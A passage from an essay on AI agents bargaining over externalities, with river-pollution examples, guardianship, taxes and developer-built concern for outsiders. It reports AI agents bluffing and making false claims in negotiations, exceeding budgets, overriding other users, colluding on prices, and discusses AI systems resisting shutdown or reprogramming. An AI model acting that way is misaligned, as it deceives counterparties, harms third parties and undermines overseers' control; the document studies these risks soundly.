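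An agent might make it harder for its owner to lie about the lowest payment they would accept if it estimated that amount from years of observation instead of asking. But the owner could switch to a less honest agent. Some models already bluff in negotiations. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reproduces a negotiation between two different models in which one made a false claim about its costs.

A neutral go-between may be more promising. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) placed a confidential language model between two parties. The model had duties to both and proposed a deal that bound them only if both accepted. Each side could still mislead the go-between, but might have less reason to hide information from it than from an opponent.

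### Taxing what people claim

To discourage absurd demands, Krier suggests a version of the Harberger tax. People regularly pay a percentage of the value they declare, so overstating it costs them money. In the usual version, they also have to sell to anyone who offers that amount.

Suppose a homeowner's true minimum is 40, and a developer turns up about once in twenty years, again with a value anywhere from 0 to 100. If the homeowner declares $r$ and pays tax at an annual rate $t$, the average yearly result is

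$$0.05 \times \frac{(r-40)(100-r)}{100} - tr.$$

The best declaration is 70 with no tax, 60 with a 1% tax, and the true minimum with a 3% tax. With a 6% tax, it is only 10, at the risk of having to sell at a loss. The right rate is the yearly chance that someone appears who would pay the true minimum, here 60% of one in twenty, or 3%. So whoever sets the rate needs to know roughly what the true minimum is, which the tax was supposed to reveal.

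The tax is also hard on people with the most to lose. The family that really needs 13 would pay more than four times as much tax as neighbours who need 3, and D, who lives downstream and owns nothing, couldn't pay it.

Krier adds that a coalition that blocks a project should compensate everyone who loses by its refusal, such as people who would have had cheaper rents. Homeowners who must pay to refuse no longer own the right to refuse. This rule may be sensible for housing, where a few owners can keep many people out. In the river case, the same rule would make people downstream pay the dye works for refusing its pollution.

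### What agents leave to government

Rich people could presumably afford better agents. Krier proposes that governments or charities fund basic agents for those who can't pay, much as they fund public defenders. People might receive "agent vouchers" that are generous for votes and healthcare but not for parking disputes. Or everyone could receive an allowance of computing power to spend as they like. Communities would also decide some questions by equal votes instead of willingness to pay.

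A voucher would help D if D already has a right to clean water, because a good agent could refuse to sell that right for too little. Without the right, D still has nothing to offer.

Krier accepts that agents can't decide who should hold which rights at the start, and that wealth affects what people do with their rights. A poor farmer, for example, might sell the right to clean air cheaply to get cash quickly. Krier would begin with the rights in existing law and leave changes to democratic politics, which agents might improve. Fish would fare badly under this approach wherever the law gives them no rights, because agents would negotiate efficiently over a river to which the fish have no legal claim.

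The state must also enforce the agreements, but nobody can force the state to keep its own promises. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits will help deter officials from abusing their power. Bargaining also can't address every danger. A person who plans to release a deadly pathogen isn't looking for a deal, so governments have to forbid and prevent such acts.

### When everyone has an agent

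Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to start negotiations earlier, run many at once and keep going for longer, because agents cost little to run. For example, an agent could start negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027.

The savings may be smaller when everyone uses AI agents. AI makes it easy to write a tailored job application, so employers receive many more of them and have more trouble finding the right person. The same could happen with clean air fees if a trucking company's agent disputes every charge and the residents' agents answer every dispute. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for things that used to be free. The internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI systems for reading their pages.

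Agents may also serve someone other than the person they represent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring to a trading platform from "bowling-shoe" agents, which users borrow from the platform. Borrowed agents are convenient and may work better on that platform, but the platform can use them to steer people towards the options it prefers. If the family borrowed its agent from a delivery platform, the platform would profit from a low clean air fee.

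Some of the benefits that Krier describes carry a similar risk. In one example, a health insurer offers a discount to customers who let their agents discourage them from buying sugary food. The agent then does a job for the insurer, though with its owner's consent. Krier expects people to abandon disloyal agents quickly because switching will be easy, but they can only do that if they notice the disloyalty.

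A perfectly loyal agent can cause a different problem. Hadfield and Koh point out that people often do better bargaining through someone less eager to agree than they are. A human negotiator with exactly the right temperament is hard to find, but an AI agent's objective is much easier to adjust. The owners therefore play a game before the bargaining starts, in which each chooses their agent's objective.

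Suppose the dye works and the laundry can gain 4 between them if the dye works cuts back from 6 units to 4. Each owner can send a mild agent, which accepts an even split, or a tough one, which refuses anything less than 3. Two mild agents get 2 each. If a tough agent faces a mild one, the tough agent gets 3 and the mild one gets 1. Two tough agents make no deal. If neither owner can predict what the other will do, then in the equilibrium where they behave alike, each sends a tough agent half the time. Both agents are therefore tough a quarter of the time, and the average total gain falls from 4 to 3. Lowering the cost of negotiation doesn't recover the loss, because both agents are doing what their owners wanted.

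Hadfield and Koh also describe a possible way out, in which agents can read each other's source code. Each owner could send a program that splits evenly with an exact copy of itself and is tough with any other program. An owner who sent a different program would get at most 1, so both would keep to the even split. But the goals of today's AI systems come out of training and aren't plainly stated in their code, and even their developers can't read those goals reliably.

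### Agents that have traded

Much of the evidence so far concerns ordinary buying and selling. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over products ranging from electronics to real estate. Sellers knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. Each buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% below that cost to 20% above the retail price. Each pair had up to 30 rounds to agree.

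The study compared unequal pairs of models with two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1. When buying from DeepSeek-R1, the weak model GPT-3.5 paid about 2% more than a second copy of DeepSeek-R1 did. GPT-3.5 did much worse as a seller, getting 14% less from DeepSeek-R1 than the second copy did. These averages cover only the 39 negotiations that every pair completed, and the most expensive items dominate them, since the average price was about $1.4 million.

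Some agents also broke their instructions. The small model Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in about 12% of cases, and the much stronger o3 in about 3%. Other buyers revealed a generous budget early and then paid more than the retail price. The models in this test are now old, so current agents probably make fewer such mistakes.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a whole market. In the larger version, agents for 100 simulated customers dealt with agents for 300 simulated businesses. In one set of tests, a customer might want a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with live music. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the usual price of the items to the customer, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If the usual price was $10, paying $9 for a meal that met every requirement gave the customer a gain of $11, while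 paying $9 for the same meal without music gave a loss of $9.

Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the software gave them the three best matches, but did less well when they had to search for themselves. Customers' total gains fell by about 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100. All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a business gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from offering something better. If agents also favoured first offers when bargaining over harms, a factory could do well just by making the first offer.

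In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 employees. In December 2025, each employee described what they wanted to buy and sell, and got $100 to spend. The agents then traded for a week without consulting them again. One agent bought the employee it represented a snowboard identical to the one he already had. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

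The company also ran three other versions of the market, which didn't lead to real exchanges. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. A broken bicycle went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

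This weakens the argument that people will quickly abandon agents that serve them badly, and gives some evidence on the game that Hadfield and Koh describe. Owners who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't get significantly better prices. In *Project Swap*, too, Anthropic found that the choice of model affected negotiations more than the instructions did. So for now, people may compete more by paying for better agents than by telling their agents to bargain harder, and that would favour the rich.

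### Deals at someone else's expense

The measures used in these markets cover only the people who trade. Bansal and colleagues added up the customers' gains, and Anthropic looked at prices and participants' satisfaction. Neither would have counted the harm to people downstream if a restaurant had poured its frying oil into the river.

Experiments on price collusion do include people outside the deal, because customers pay higher prices when sellers collude. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also reports collusion in experiments with groups of Claude agents.

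*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) tested agents whose decisions affected other people directly. Simulated users shared things such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. Clear priorities and a designated leader improved the results where agents shared a budget. Every user in these tests had an agent, so the tests did not cover parties without one, such as the fish.

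Cheaper bargaining could help or harm the fish, depending on what the parties agree to. Suppose the dye works has the right to pollute and runs at 6 units, earning 36 and costing the laundry 24. Each unit also does 2 of harm to the fish, for a total of 12. If the laundry pays the dye works to cut back to 4 units, the harm to the fish falls to 8. Neither party intends this benefit, which arises because less pollution is better for both the laundry and the fish.

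Now suppose the laundry's agent finds a pipe that carries the dye past the laundry and costs 5 to run. The dye works can stay at 6 units and the laundry suffers no damage, so together they have 31, compared with 16 if the dye works cuts back. But the pipe ends where the fish spawn, and each unit there does them 6 of harm, so the harm to the fish rises to 36. Both bargainers are pleased with the deal, but the total for everyone, including the fish, falls from 0 before the deal to −5.

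An AI agent that searches thousands of possible agreements for the one that best suits its principal will tend to find those that shift costs onto people outside the negotiation, because everyone taking part demands compensation. A more capable agent will find more of these agreements.

The clean air fee has the same weakness. Suppose a truck would do 5 of harm on the family's street, and the family's agent charges it 5 to enter. A detour costs the trucking company 1 and does 6 of harm on another street, where people have no agent or no right to charge. The truck takes the detour. Vouchers would solve this if everyone on the other street had both an agent and a right to clean air, but they would not protect a marsh beside the ring road.

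Krier gives the example of a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party and has to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access. This works if the beach closes for only one afternoon. If the billionaire wants to close it permanently, the people who would have used it in 2086 also lose access, but nobody can make them an offer. The deal would still look unanimous if all of today's visitors accepted.

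A deal sometimes fails even when everyone who needs to agree is alive and has an agent. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce what people can spend at other firms. Suppose each of ten firms can save 3 by replacing its workers, but doing so reduces spending at every firm, including its own, by 1. A firm that does this alone gains 2, but if all ten do it, each saves 3 and loses 10 in sales.

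Workers can have their agents bargain with their own employer, but most of the sales lost through layoffs are lost by other firms, which are not part of that bargain. The firms could make a pact among themselves, but a firm that stays out while the other nine keep their workers gains 2, and it gains nothing by joining. *The AI Layoff Trap* concludes that the obstacle is each firm's incentive to defect, which would remain even if negotiation were free. Even a successful pact would protect workers only because they are customers, so it would not take into account someone who already had no income.

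Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, warn that an economy of AI agents is developing without a plan and could worsen inequality. They discuss ways to design it deliberately, including auctions that allocate resources fairly. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, asks whether a person harmed by the combined result of many agents' deals can reach someone with the authority to put it right. A family could complain about the trucks themselves, but the fish would need a guardian to complain for them.

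### Merging objectives

AI systems might not need to bargain repeatedly if they could merge. The programmer Wei Dai suggested in 2019 that AI systems could coordinate easily by combining their utility functions. The systems at the dye works and the laundry, for example, could hand control to a successor that pursues the aims of both. The successor would have no reason to bluff or threaten itself, and it wouldn't need a court to enforce its own plans.

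John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what such a combined objective has to look like. If the new system chooses consistently under uncertainty and never goes against something all its members prefer, it must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities,

$$w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n.$$

If the merged system gives money equal weight for the dye works and the laundry, it chooses 4 units, the same as after a successful bargain. A single owner of both businesses would choose the same amount.

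Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine who the members are or how much weight each gets. If membership is voluntary, each system will insist on doing at least as well as it could on its own. The dye works, which earns 36 without a deal, will join only if the others make up for the 4 it loses by cutting back. A system with valuable property or a credible threat can demand more. People without income probably don't own a system that anyone needs to merge with, and the fish have nothing they could withhold in bargaining.

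The members would also have a reason to misrepresent themselves. If the dye works' owner can rewrite the system's objective just before the merger, they can make the system look much harder to satisfy. This is the same game of choosing an agent's preferences, but the stakes are higher because the result may be permanent.

Even a fair starting weight may not last. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell showed in 2017 that when members disagree about what will happen, an efficient merged system gives more weight over time to those who predict correctly. Suppose one member thinks a wet year is 80% likely, another thinks it is 40% likely, and they start with equal weights. After a wet year, the first has twice the weight of the second. Members accept this in advance because each expects to be right. A member that represented the fish but forecast badly would gradually lose influence.

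In *Worse Together*, a single agent served groups better than separate agents did, which suggests that merging could bring gains. But that agent served everyone because the researchers set it up that way, whereas a merger that self-interested systems negotiate among themselves would serve its members.

The fish can still benefit if one of the members cares about them. Suppose an angling club's system joins the merger, and each unit of dye costs the club 1 in lost fishing. The merged system then chooses 3.5 units instead of 4. It would choose 3 if it instead counted the fish's own loss of 2 per unit. But the other members might find it cheaper to offer the club a pond stocked with farmed trout. If the club accepts, the merged system goes back to 4 units, because no member gives any weight to the fish in the river anymore.

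## Paying, appointing or legislating on behalf of others

The angling club would have turned down the trout pond if its members had cared about the fish in the river for their own sake. Many people care about animals they will never see or strangers not yet born. They can pay for protection themselves, appoint someone to act for the absent party, or press for a change in the law. AI developers can also train their models to consider people and animals outside the deal.

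### A hundred people who care

People who pay for protection become the buyers that a missing market lacked. Suppose 100 people want a cleaner river, and the dye works has the right to pollute and runs at 6 units. Cutting back to 4 units would cost the owner 4 in profit but would be worth 8 to the 100 people in total, or 0.08 each. If each of them gave 0.04, they could cover the owner's loss and all come out ahead.

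Suppose they give to a fund that buys as large a cut as it can afford. A cut of $x$ units costs $x^2$ and is worth $0.04x$ to each person. If everyone gives 0.04, the fund has 4 and buys a cut of 2 units. If one person keeps her money, the fund has 3.96 and buys a cut of 1.99 units. She saves 0.04 and loses only 0.0004 in value because the river is slightly dirtier.

No single payment makes much difference, so each person is tempted to *free-ride*, or enjoy what the others pay for. If all 100 people consider only their own benefit, they stop giving when a slightly larger cut would cost as much as it is worth to one person. This happens when $2x = 0.04$, so the fund buys a cut of 0.02 units, a hundredth of the best amount.

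Real people are more generous than this. According to a 1995 survey by the economist John Ledyard, subjects in laboratory versions of the problem typically start by giving 40% to 60% of their money, but they give less as the rounds go on.

### Ecuador's offer

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave 846 million barrels of oil, about a fifth of the country's reserves, under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon if other countries and private donors gave $3.6 billion, half the revenue that Ecuador would give up. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador* (2013) reports that when Correa ended the plan in August 2013, donors had committed $52.2 million, about 1.5% of the sum, and had paid $10.2 million, or 0.3%. Italy had promised $44.1 million and paid $3.9 million. In a televised speech announcing the decision, Correa said that Ecuador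 had not been "asking for charity" (PBS, 2013).

Free-riding fits this result well, since keeping the carbon in the ground would have benefited every country whether it paid or not. But donors had other reasons to hold back. Some doubted Correa's commitment because Ecuador was expanding oil and mining elsewhere in the Amazon. The German official Gudrun Kopp warned in 2011 that paying into such a fund could set an expensive precedent, which is also a worry when paying a dye works to cut back.

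### Paying only if others pay

A *conditional pledge* is a promise to pay only if enough other people do. Ecuador's plan included a weak version. If the fund didn't reach $100 million by the end of 2011, the government could end the plan and would refund donors. In January 2012, the government announced that pledges had reached $116 million, but about $47 million of this was German aid that would bypass the fund, and most of the rest never arrived. The target was less than 3% of the price, so reaching it didn't secure the forest.

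Ecuador had promised to refund larger donors if it ever drilled, and the refunds mostly worked. By the end of 2014, the fund had returned $8.6 million of the $10.6 million it had received, according to the accounts in UNDP's *Ecuador Yasuni Capital Window*. The fund had paid nothing to the projects it was supposed to finance.

Under a stricter pledge on the river, each of the 100 people promises 0.04, and nobody pays unless the pledges reach the full 4. Anyone who drops out saves 0.04 but loses 0.08, because the deal collapses. So pledging is the best choice for each person if all the others pledge. If the others don't, one more pledge achieves nothing, and the group can get stuck with no pledges. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the organiser pay a small bonus to everyone who pledged if the total falls short. Pledging is then better than staying out, whatever the others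 do.

This depends on needing everyone's pledge. One person who doesn't care about the river, or who misses the email, can stop the deal. The organisers could allow for that by asking for 0.05 each, so that 80 pledges are enough. But if a donor thinks each of the others has an 80% chance of pledging, her pledge decides the outcome about 10% of the time, which is worth 0.008 to her on average. She has to pay about 58% of the time, which costs her 0.029 on average, so she does better by not pledging.

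AI agents could collect such pledges from thousands of people at almost no cost, but that wouldn't change this calculation. The 100 people would also stop at a cut of 2 units even if a larger cut would help the fish a great deal. The people who care about the fish pay for the cut, while the polluter is no worse off.

### Appointing a guardian

A *guardian* is a person, organisation or AI agent that acts for an interest when its holder can't. Guardians address the fourth condition, low transaction costs in bargaining between rights-holders, because they can negotiate and go to court on a rights-holder's behalf.

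In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the American law professor Christopher Stone proposed that courts appoint guardians for natural objects, as they do for people who can't manage their own affairs. At the time, a polluted stream usually came before a court only if someone downstream sued over their own losses. That person could decide not to sue, or could settle for cash and leave the stream as it was. Under Stone's proposal, the guardian would sue in the stream's name, the court would count the damage to the stream itself, and the money would go into a trust fund to repair it. Stone answered the objection that nobody knows what a stream wants by arguing that it is easier to tell when a lawn needs water than whether the United States wants to appeal a case, yet lawyers regularly speak for the United States.

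A guardian would solve one of the fish's earlier problems. When the fish held a right to clean water, the dye works had to stay shut because nobody could accept a payment for them. A guardian could let the works run at 4 units in return for 24, and spend the money on a spawning ground upstream. Each unit of dyeing harms the fish by 4, so they come out ahead if the spawning ground is worth more than 16 to them.

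New Zealand has tried something close to Stone's idea. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two guardians who act in its name. The Māori tribes, or *iwi*, with interests in the river nominate one guardian, and the government nominates the other. The guardians must act in the river's interests, and the country's Auditor-General checks their accounts. Taxpayers provide much of the money. According to the NZ Herald, the settlement included $30 million for a fund to improve the river's health and $1 million to set up the legal framework, as well as $80 million in financial redress.

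The guardians' powers are narrower than the phrase "legal person" suggests. The Act doesn't limit existing private property in the river or change anyone's rights to its water or fish, unless it expressly provides otherwise. The government acknowledges in the Act that diverting the river's headwaters for a power scheme remains a significant grievance for the Whanganui iwi, but legal personhood didn't by itself bring that water back. Legal personhood mainly affects officials, who have to take the river's status into account when making decisions that affect it.

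New Zealand officials normally disregard a project's effects on anyone who has consented to it. A clause on the Whanganui River makes an exception, requiring officials to consider harm to the river even if its guardians agree in writing. This protects the river from careless or captured guardians, but it also weakens the guardians' bargaining position, because a company that pays for their consent can't be sure of getting permission.

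Simon (2026), in *The limits of legal personhood*, objects that the river becomes a legal subject only through human proxies whose role the state defines, and that the state keeps the real power to decide. Simon is mainly concerned with Māori authority over the river, but fish are in a similar position because they have no say in who speaks for them or when that person should be removed.

### Gorillas with wallets

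AI has helped to represent animals in at least one small pilot. *What gorillas with digital wallets can teach us about financing nature* (Callesen, 2026) describes how the organisation Tehanu worked with the Rwandan government in August 2024 to give a group of mountain gorillas digital wallets. Cameras recognised each gorilla by its nose pattern. A language model trained on several hundred ecological studies inferred what the gorillas needed most, such as veterinary care or the removal of snares. After a ranger removed a snare and someone verified the removal, a human trustee approved a payment from the wallet to the ranger's phone.

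ExplorersWeb's *Startup Uses AI to Give Animals Bank Accounts* is more sceptical. It reports that the money came from existing conservation funds, so the wallets changed how people directed the money but didn't add to it. It also describes the AI as doing the spending, which doesn't match Callesen's account of a human trustee. Brookings' *Interspecies money is here* names Tehanu itself as the trustee. If that is right, the organisation that built the model of the gorillas' needs also approved the spending.

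Tehanu has also estimated that a living mountain gorilla is worth about $3.55 million. Callesen explains that this figure combines aesthetic, economic and other kinds of value, and is meant to justify representing gorillas in the market. Like the anglers' payments for fishing rights, it mostly reflects what the animals are worth to people.

The payments also need careful design, because paying people for each snare they remove gives them a reason to set snares. Callesen warns more generally that badly structured payments can have unintended consequences, and asks who decides what a species needs.

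### How much a mistaken guardian can cost

Perrier derives a limit on the damage that a mistaken AI delegate can do to its principal. To apply it to the fish, suppose their guardian can afford one of three projects.

| Project | True value to the fish | Guardian's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| River filters | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Shade trees on the bank | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Extra trout from a hatchery | 5 | 8 | 3 |

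The guardian chooses the extra trout, which have the highest score, and the fish lose 5 compared with the filters.

In general, let $W(z)$ be the true value of option $z$ to the principal, $U(z)$ the agent's score for it, and $D(z) = U(z) - W(z)$ the error. If $a$ is the best option for the principal and $b$ is the one the agent picks, the loss is

$$W(a) - W(b) = [U(a) - U(b)] + [D(b) - D(a)].$$

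The agent picked $b$ because nothing scores higher, so the first bracket can't be positive. The loss is therefore at most $D(b) - D(a)$. If no error is larger than some number $m$ in either direction, this difference is at most $2m$:

$$W(a) - W(b) \leq D(b) - D(a) \leq 2m.$$

The largest error in the table is 3, so the loss can't exceed 6. The limit is twice the largest error because the agent may both underrate the best project and overrate a worse one. An agent that overrated every project by 3 would cause no loss, since it would still rank them correctly.

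The bound holds only if the agent gets its highest-scoring option and the error is limited across every option the budget allows. The score and the true value must also be on the same scale, because otherwise their difference is meaningless.

When an agent represents a person, someone can estimate how accurately it judges that person's preferences. In *Project Swap*, Anthropic could compare its agents' rankings of books with the employees' own. This check is impossible for a trout, which can't tell us how it ranks filters against shade trees.

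Comparing two guardians' scores for the same project can reveal a large error but can't rule one out. If the scores differ by 6, at least one must be wrong by 3 or more. But if they agree, both guardians may have learned the same mistake from the same studies.

Unlike people who will live in 2086, animals can provide some evidence about themselves. Researchers can learn something about what an individual fish prefers by letting it choose between two tanks, measuring its stress hormones, or seeing how hard it will work to reach deeper water. These tests don't settle whether a few long lives are better than many short ones, or how to count the insects that the trout eat.

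A capable agent can also make a guardian's scores less reliable by inventing new projects. Suppose biologists have checked the scores for ten familiar projects and found no error above 1. The error could still be larger for an eleventh project that the agent has invented. If the agent searches thousands of ideas for the highest score, it will tend to find the ones whose scores are most inflated.

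### AI systems that speak for themselves

AI systems with interests of their own might not need a guardian. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should let sufficiently advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Their reason is human safety, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious.

The argument starts with an AI company that finds its system's goals differ somewhat from the company's. The company will want to shut the system down or reprogram it, and the system has reason to resist. Each side may then do best by disabling the other first, even though both would prefer peace to mutual attack. For example, suppose each side gets 3 if both are peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Attacking is then better for each side whatever the other does.

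If the two sides can also trade, and peaceful trade over many years adds 5 for each, then mutual peace is worth 8 to each side and neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner for 4. Salib and Goldstein compare this to countries that avoid war with their trading partners. With these numbers, though, a side that expects an attack should still attack, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

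Salib and Goldstein don't think a bare right, such as a right not to be shut down, would achieve the same thing. People couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it as AI systems grew more capable, and such a right mostly moves value from one side to the other. A contract makes both sides better off, so each has a reason to keep the arrangement going. They therefore suggest that even people who are mainly worried about AI suffering should favour contract and property rights.

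That advice may be sound for an AI system with something to sell. But the fish can't trade or threaten anyone, so a protective right is about the only kind they could use. A small, outdated AI model that could suffer might be closer to the fish than to its more capable successors, because the right to own property wouldn't help it much if nobody wanted its work.

The proposal could also affect people without income, because AI systems that own property can bid for land and energy. Salib and Goldstein answer that people may have something to offer for longer than many expect, even if AI systems become better at everything, because a system's time could be too valuable to spend on minor tasks. If a system earns 100 an hour from research, it would pay a person nearly 100 to do an hour of its paperwork. But if it can run a copy of itself for 1 an hour, it won't pay a person more than about 1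 for the same work. Both would still gain from the trade, but the person's pay may be too low to live on.

### Pigou's rule and the missing estimate

A government can tax the dye works without the fish having to bargain. The modern form of the rule Pigou set out in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) sets the tax on each unit equal to the harm that one more unit does at the best level of activity. This restores the condition that there are no externalities, because the polluter pays for the effect on others.

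With a tax of $t$ per unit, the dye works runs at $6 - t/2$ units. If the laundry loses 4 per unit and the fish lose 2, on a common scale, the right tax is 6 and the dye works runs at 3 units. The government collects 18, which it could spend on the river or on people without income. The dye works pays the tax, along with any customers who face higher prices. The laundry gets cleaner water but no money, so it has no reason to close down and live off selling pollution rights.

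If the tax is wrong by $e$, the net gain falls by $e^2/4$. The net gain, counting everyone, is 9 with the right tax, 8 if officials count only the laundry and set the tax at 4, and 0 without a tax. A tax that ignores the fish still protects them quite well here, but only because the same dirt harms the laundry. If the river had no laundry, these officials would set the tax at zero.

The laundry can show its accounts to whoever sets the tax. Wild animals can't, so economists often survey people about what they would pay to prevent the harm. In a study from the early 1990s by William Desvousges and colleagues, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from ponds of waste oil, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000. A tax based on these answers would treat the death of 2,000 birds as about as bad as the death of 200,000.

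The estimated value of Yasuní's forest depends heavily on the method. The Convention on Biological Diversity cites a 2007 study that valued the services of the whole park's forest at $2 billion to $5.4 billion a year. The oil block covers about 15% of the park, so its share is roughly $300 million to $810 million a year. Without discounting, that adds up to $30 billion to $81 billion over a century, more than the study's $14 billion to $28 billion valuation of the oil. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the services are worth only about $9 billion to $26 billion, so it is unclear whether they are worth more than the oil. The study's own undiscounted totals for the block are far higher, up to $750 billion, but they don't follow from its annual figures.

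The study also took its prices from research on other forests. A single figure for nutrient recycling made up more than half of the low estimate for the main forest type. The remaining items were all benefits to people, such as food, medicine, recreation and a stable climate.

Perrier extends Pigou's remedy to AI systems that change what people believe or want. An institution would charge for the manipulation according to the harm it does. This harm could be even harder to estimate than harm from pollution, because someone who has come to like the result may honestly report no harm.

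### Going to court afterwards

Liability also makes polluters pay, but a court sets the amount after the harm has happened, so nobody has to predict the damage in advance. If the laundry can always recover its loss of 4 per unit, the dye works expects to pay that amount and cuts back to 4 units, as it would under a tax of 4 per unit.

This works less well when victims don't always sue. If the laundry goes to court only half the time, the dye works expects to pay 2 per unit and runs at 5 units. The court could correct for this by doubling the damages, provided it knows how often victims sue.

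Liability also works only if the dye works still exists when it has to pay damages. The legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out in the 1980s that a firm has too little reason to be careful if it can't pay for all the harm it might do, or if it will probably escape being sued. Both problems are severe for the people of 2086, because by the time they can sue, the owner will probably be dead and the company closed. A government could require the dye works to buy insurance or deposit money in advance, but then somebody has to estimate the future harm after all. For harm to fish, liability also depends on a guardian or another plaintiff who can bring the case.

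### When voters choose a ban

Governments can also prohibit a harm without putting a price on it. Ten years after Correa gave up on foreign donors, 58.95% of Ecuadorian voters supported ending drilling in the Yasuní block (Morales, 2024, *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero en amazónico Parque Nacional*). A vote avoids the free-rider problem because the result binds even those who would rather not pay. This time the cost fell on Ecuador, which gets about a tenth of its oil from Yasuní.

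Oil production continued despite the vote. The Constitutional Court had set a deadline of August 2024 for closing all 247 wells, but only 10 had shut two years after the vote, according to CuencaHighLife's *Two years after voters ordered an end to Yasuni oil production*. The government said that closing them all within a year would damage the environment and cost more than it could afford. Silva (2026), in *Fuse Failure Shuts 161 Ecuador Oil Wells at Referendum-Hit ITT Block*, reported that a blown fuse in September 2026 briefly halted 161 wells and cut output by about 25,000 barrels. Amazon Watch's *Three Years After Ecuador’s Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows* (2026) recounts that members of the indigenous Waorani people marched in protest the same month.

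Most voters had backed protecting the forest and a court had ordered it, but its protection still depended on a government that earned money from the oil.

### Building concern into the model

An AI developer can change the objective of the dye works' system so that it gives some weight to the river even when nobody makes the dye works pay for harming it. The other approaches keep the system's objective the same and change the conditions it operates under.

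Anthropic attempts something like this in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. It wants Claude to care about the people its actions affect as well as the people it works for, and not to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent its interests. Anthropic also wants Claude to weigh the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally, and to respect things that it inherits and can't replace, including in the natural world.

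These instructions clearly cover the fish, and probably the people of 2086 as well. But Anthropic wants Claude to take special responsibility for harm it causes, and to be much more reluctant to intervene against harms nobody has asked it to address. Claude would therefore have a reason to take the fish into account when deciding how much to dye if it ran the dye works, but it wouldn't have a guardian's duties if it worked for the laundry. The constitution also leaves most of the weighing to Claude's judgement, so nobody can use it to work out how many units of dyeing a healthy river is worth.

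Competition could reduce this concern, because the dye works' owner pays for it. Without any tax or liability, a system that fully counted the harm to the laundry and the fish would run at 3 units and earn 27, while a system that ignored the harm would run at 6 and earn 36. The owner would give up 9 by using the first system, so a rival developer could win the business by offering one that ignores the harm.

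The law can make it much cheaper for an owner to use a considerate system. If the dye works has to compensate the laundry for its loss of 4 per unit, the indifferent system now runs at 4 units and keeps 16 after damages. The considerate system still runs at 3 units and keeps 15, so caring about the fish costs the owner only 1, which a small advantage such as a better reputation might cover. The owner's only remaining financial reason to prefer the indifferent system is that the law still ignores the harm to the fish.

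Other things may slow the erosion. Developers usually sell the same few models to millions of customers, so one dyer can't easily demand a version without scruples. Some customers may also prefer a model that is unlikely to get them sued. A developer whose model gives the river some weight may attract users who care about the river, though not an owner who is indifferent to it.

The evidence on whether such concern survives commercial pressure is mostly indirect. El and Zou's models became more misleading when trained to win over an audience, despite instructions to be truthful. In the Andon Labs test, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the month after publishing the constitution, proposed common prices to rival sellers, although higher prices would have hurt customers outside the agreement. That was a simulation, and a model may behave differently when the customers appear to be real.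 Still, the result suggests that a developer's written rules don't reliably protect outsiders when a model is pursuing profit.

An owner can also start with a model whose weights are public and train it to maximize the dye works' profits. Developers could agree to train every model they release to give some weight to outsiders' interests, but each would gain customers by breaking the agreement. A law that applied to all of them would remove that advantage, at least where the government could check what the models do.
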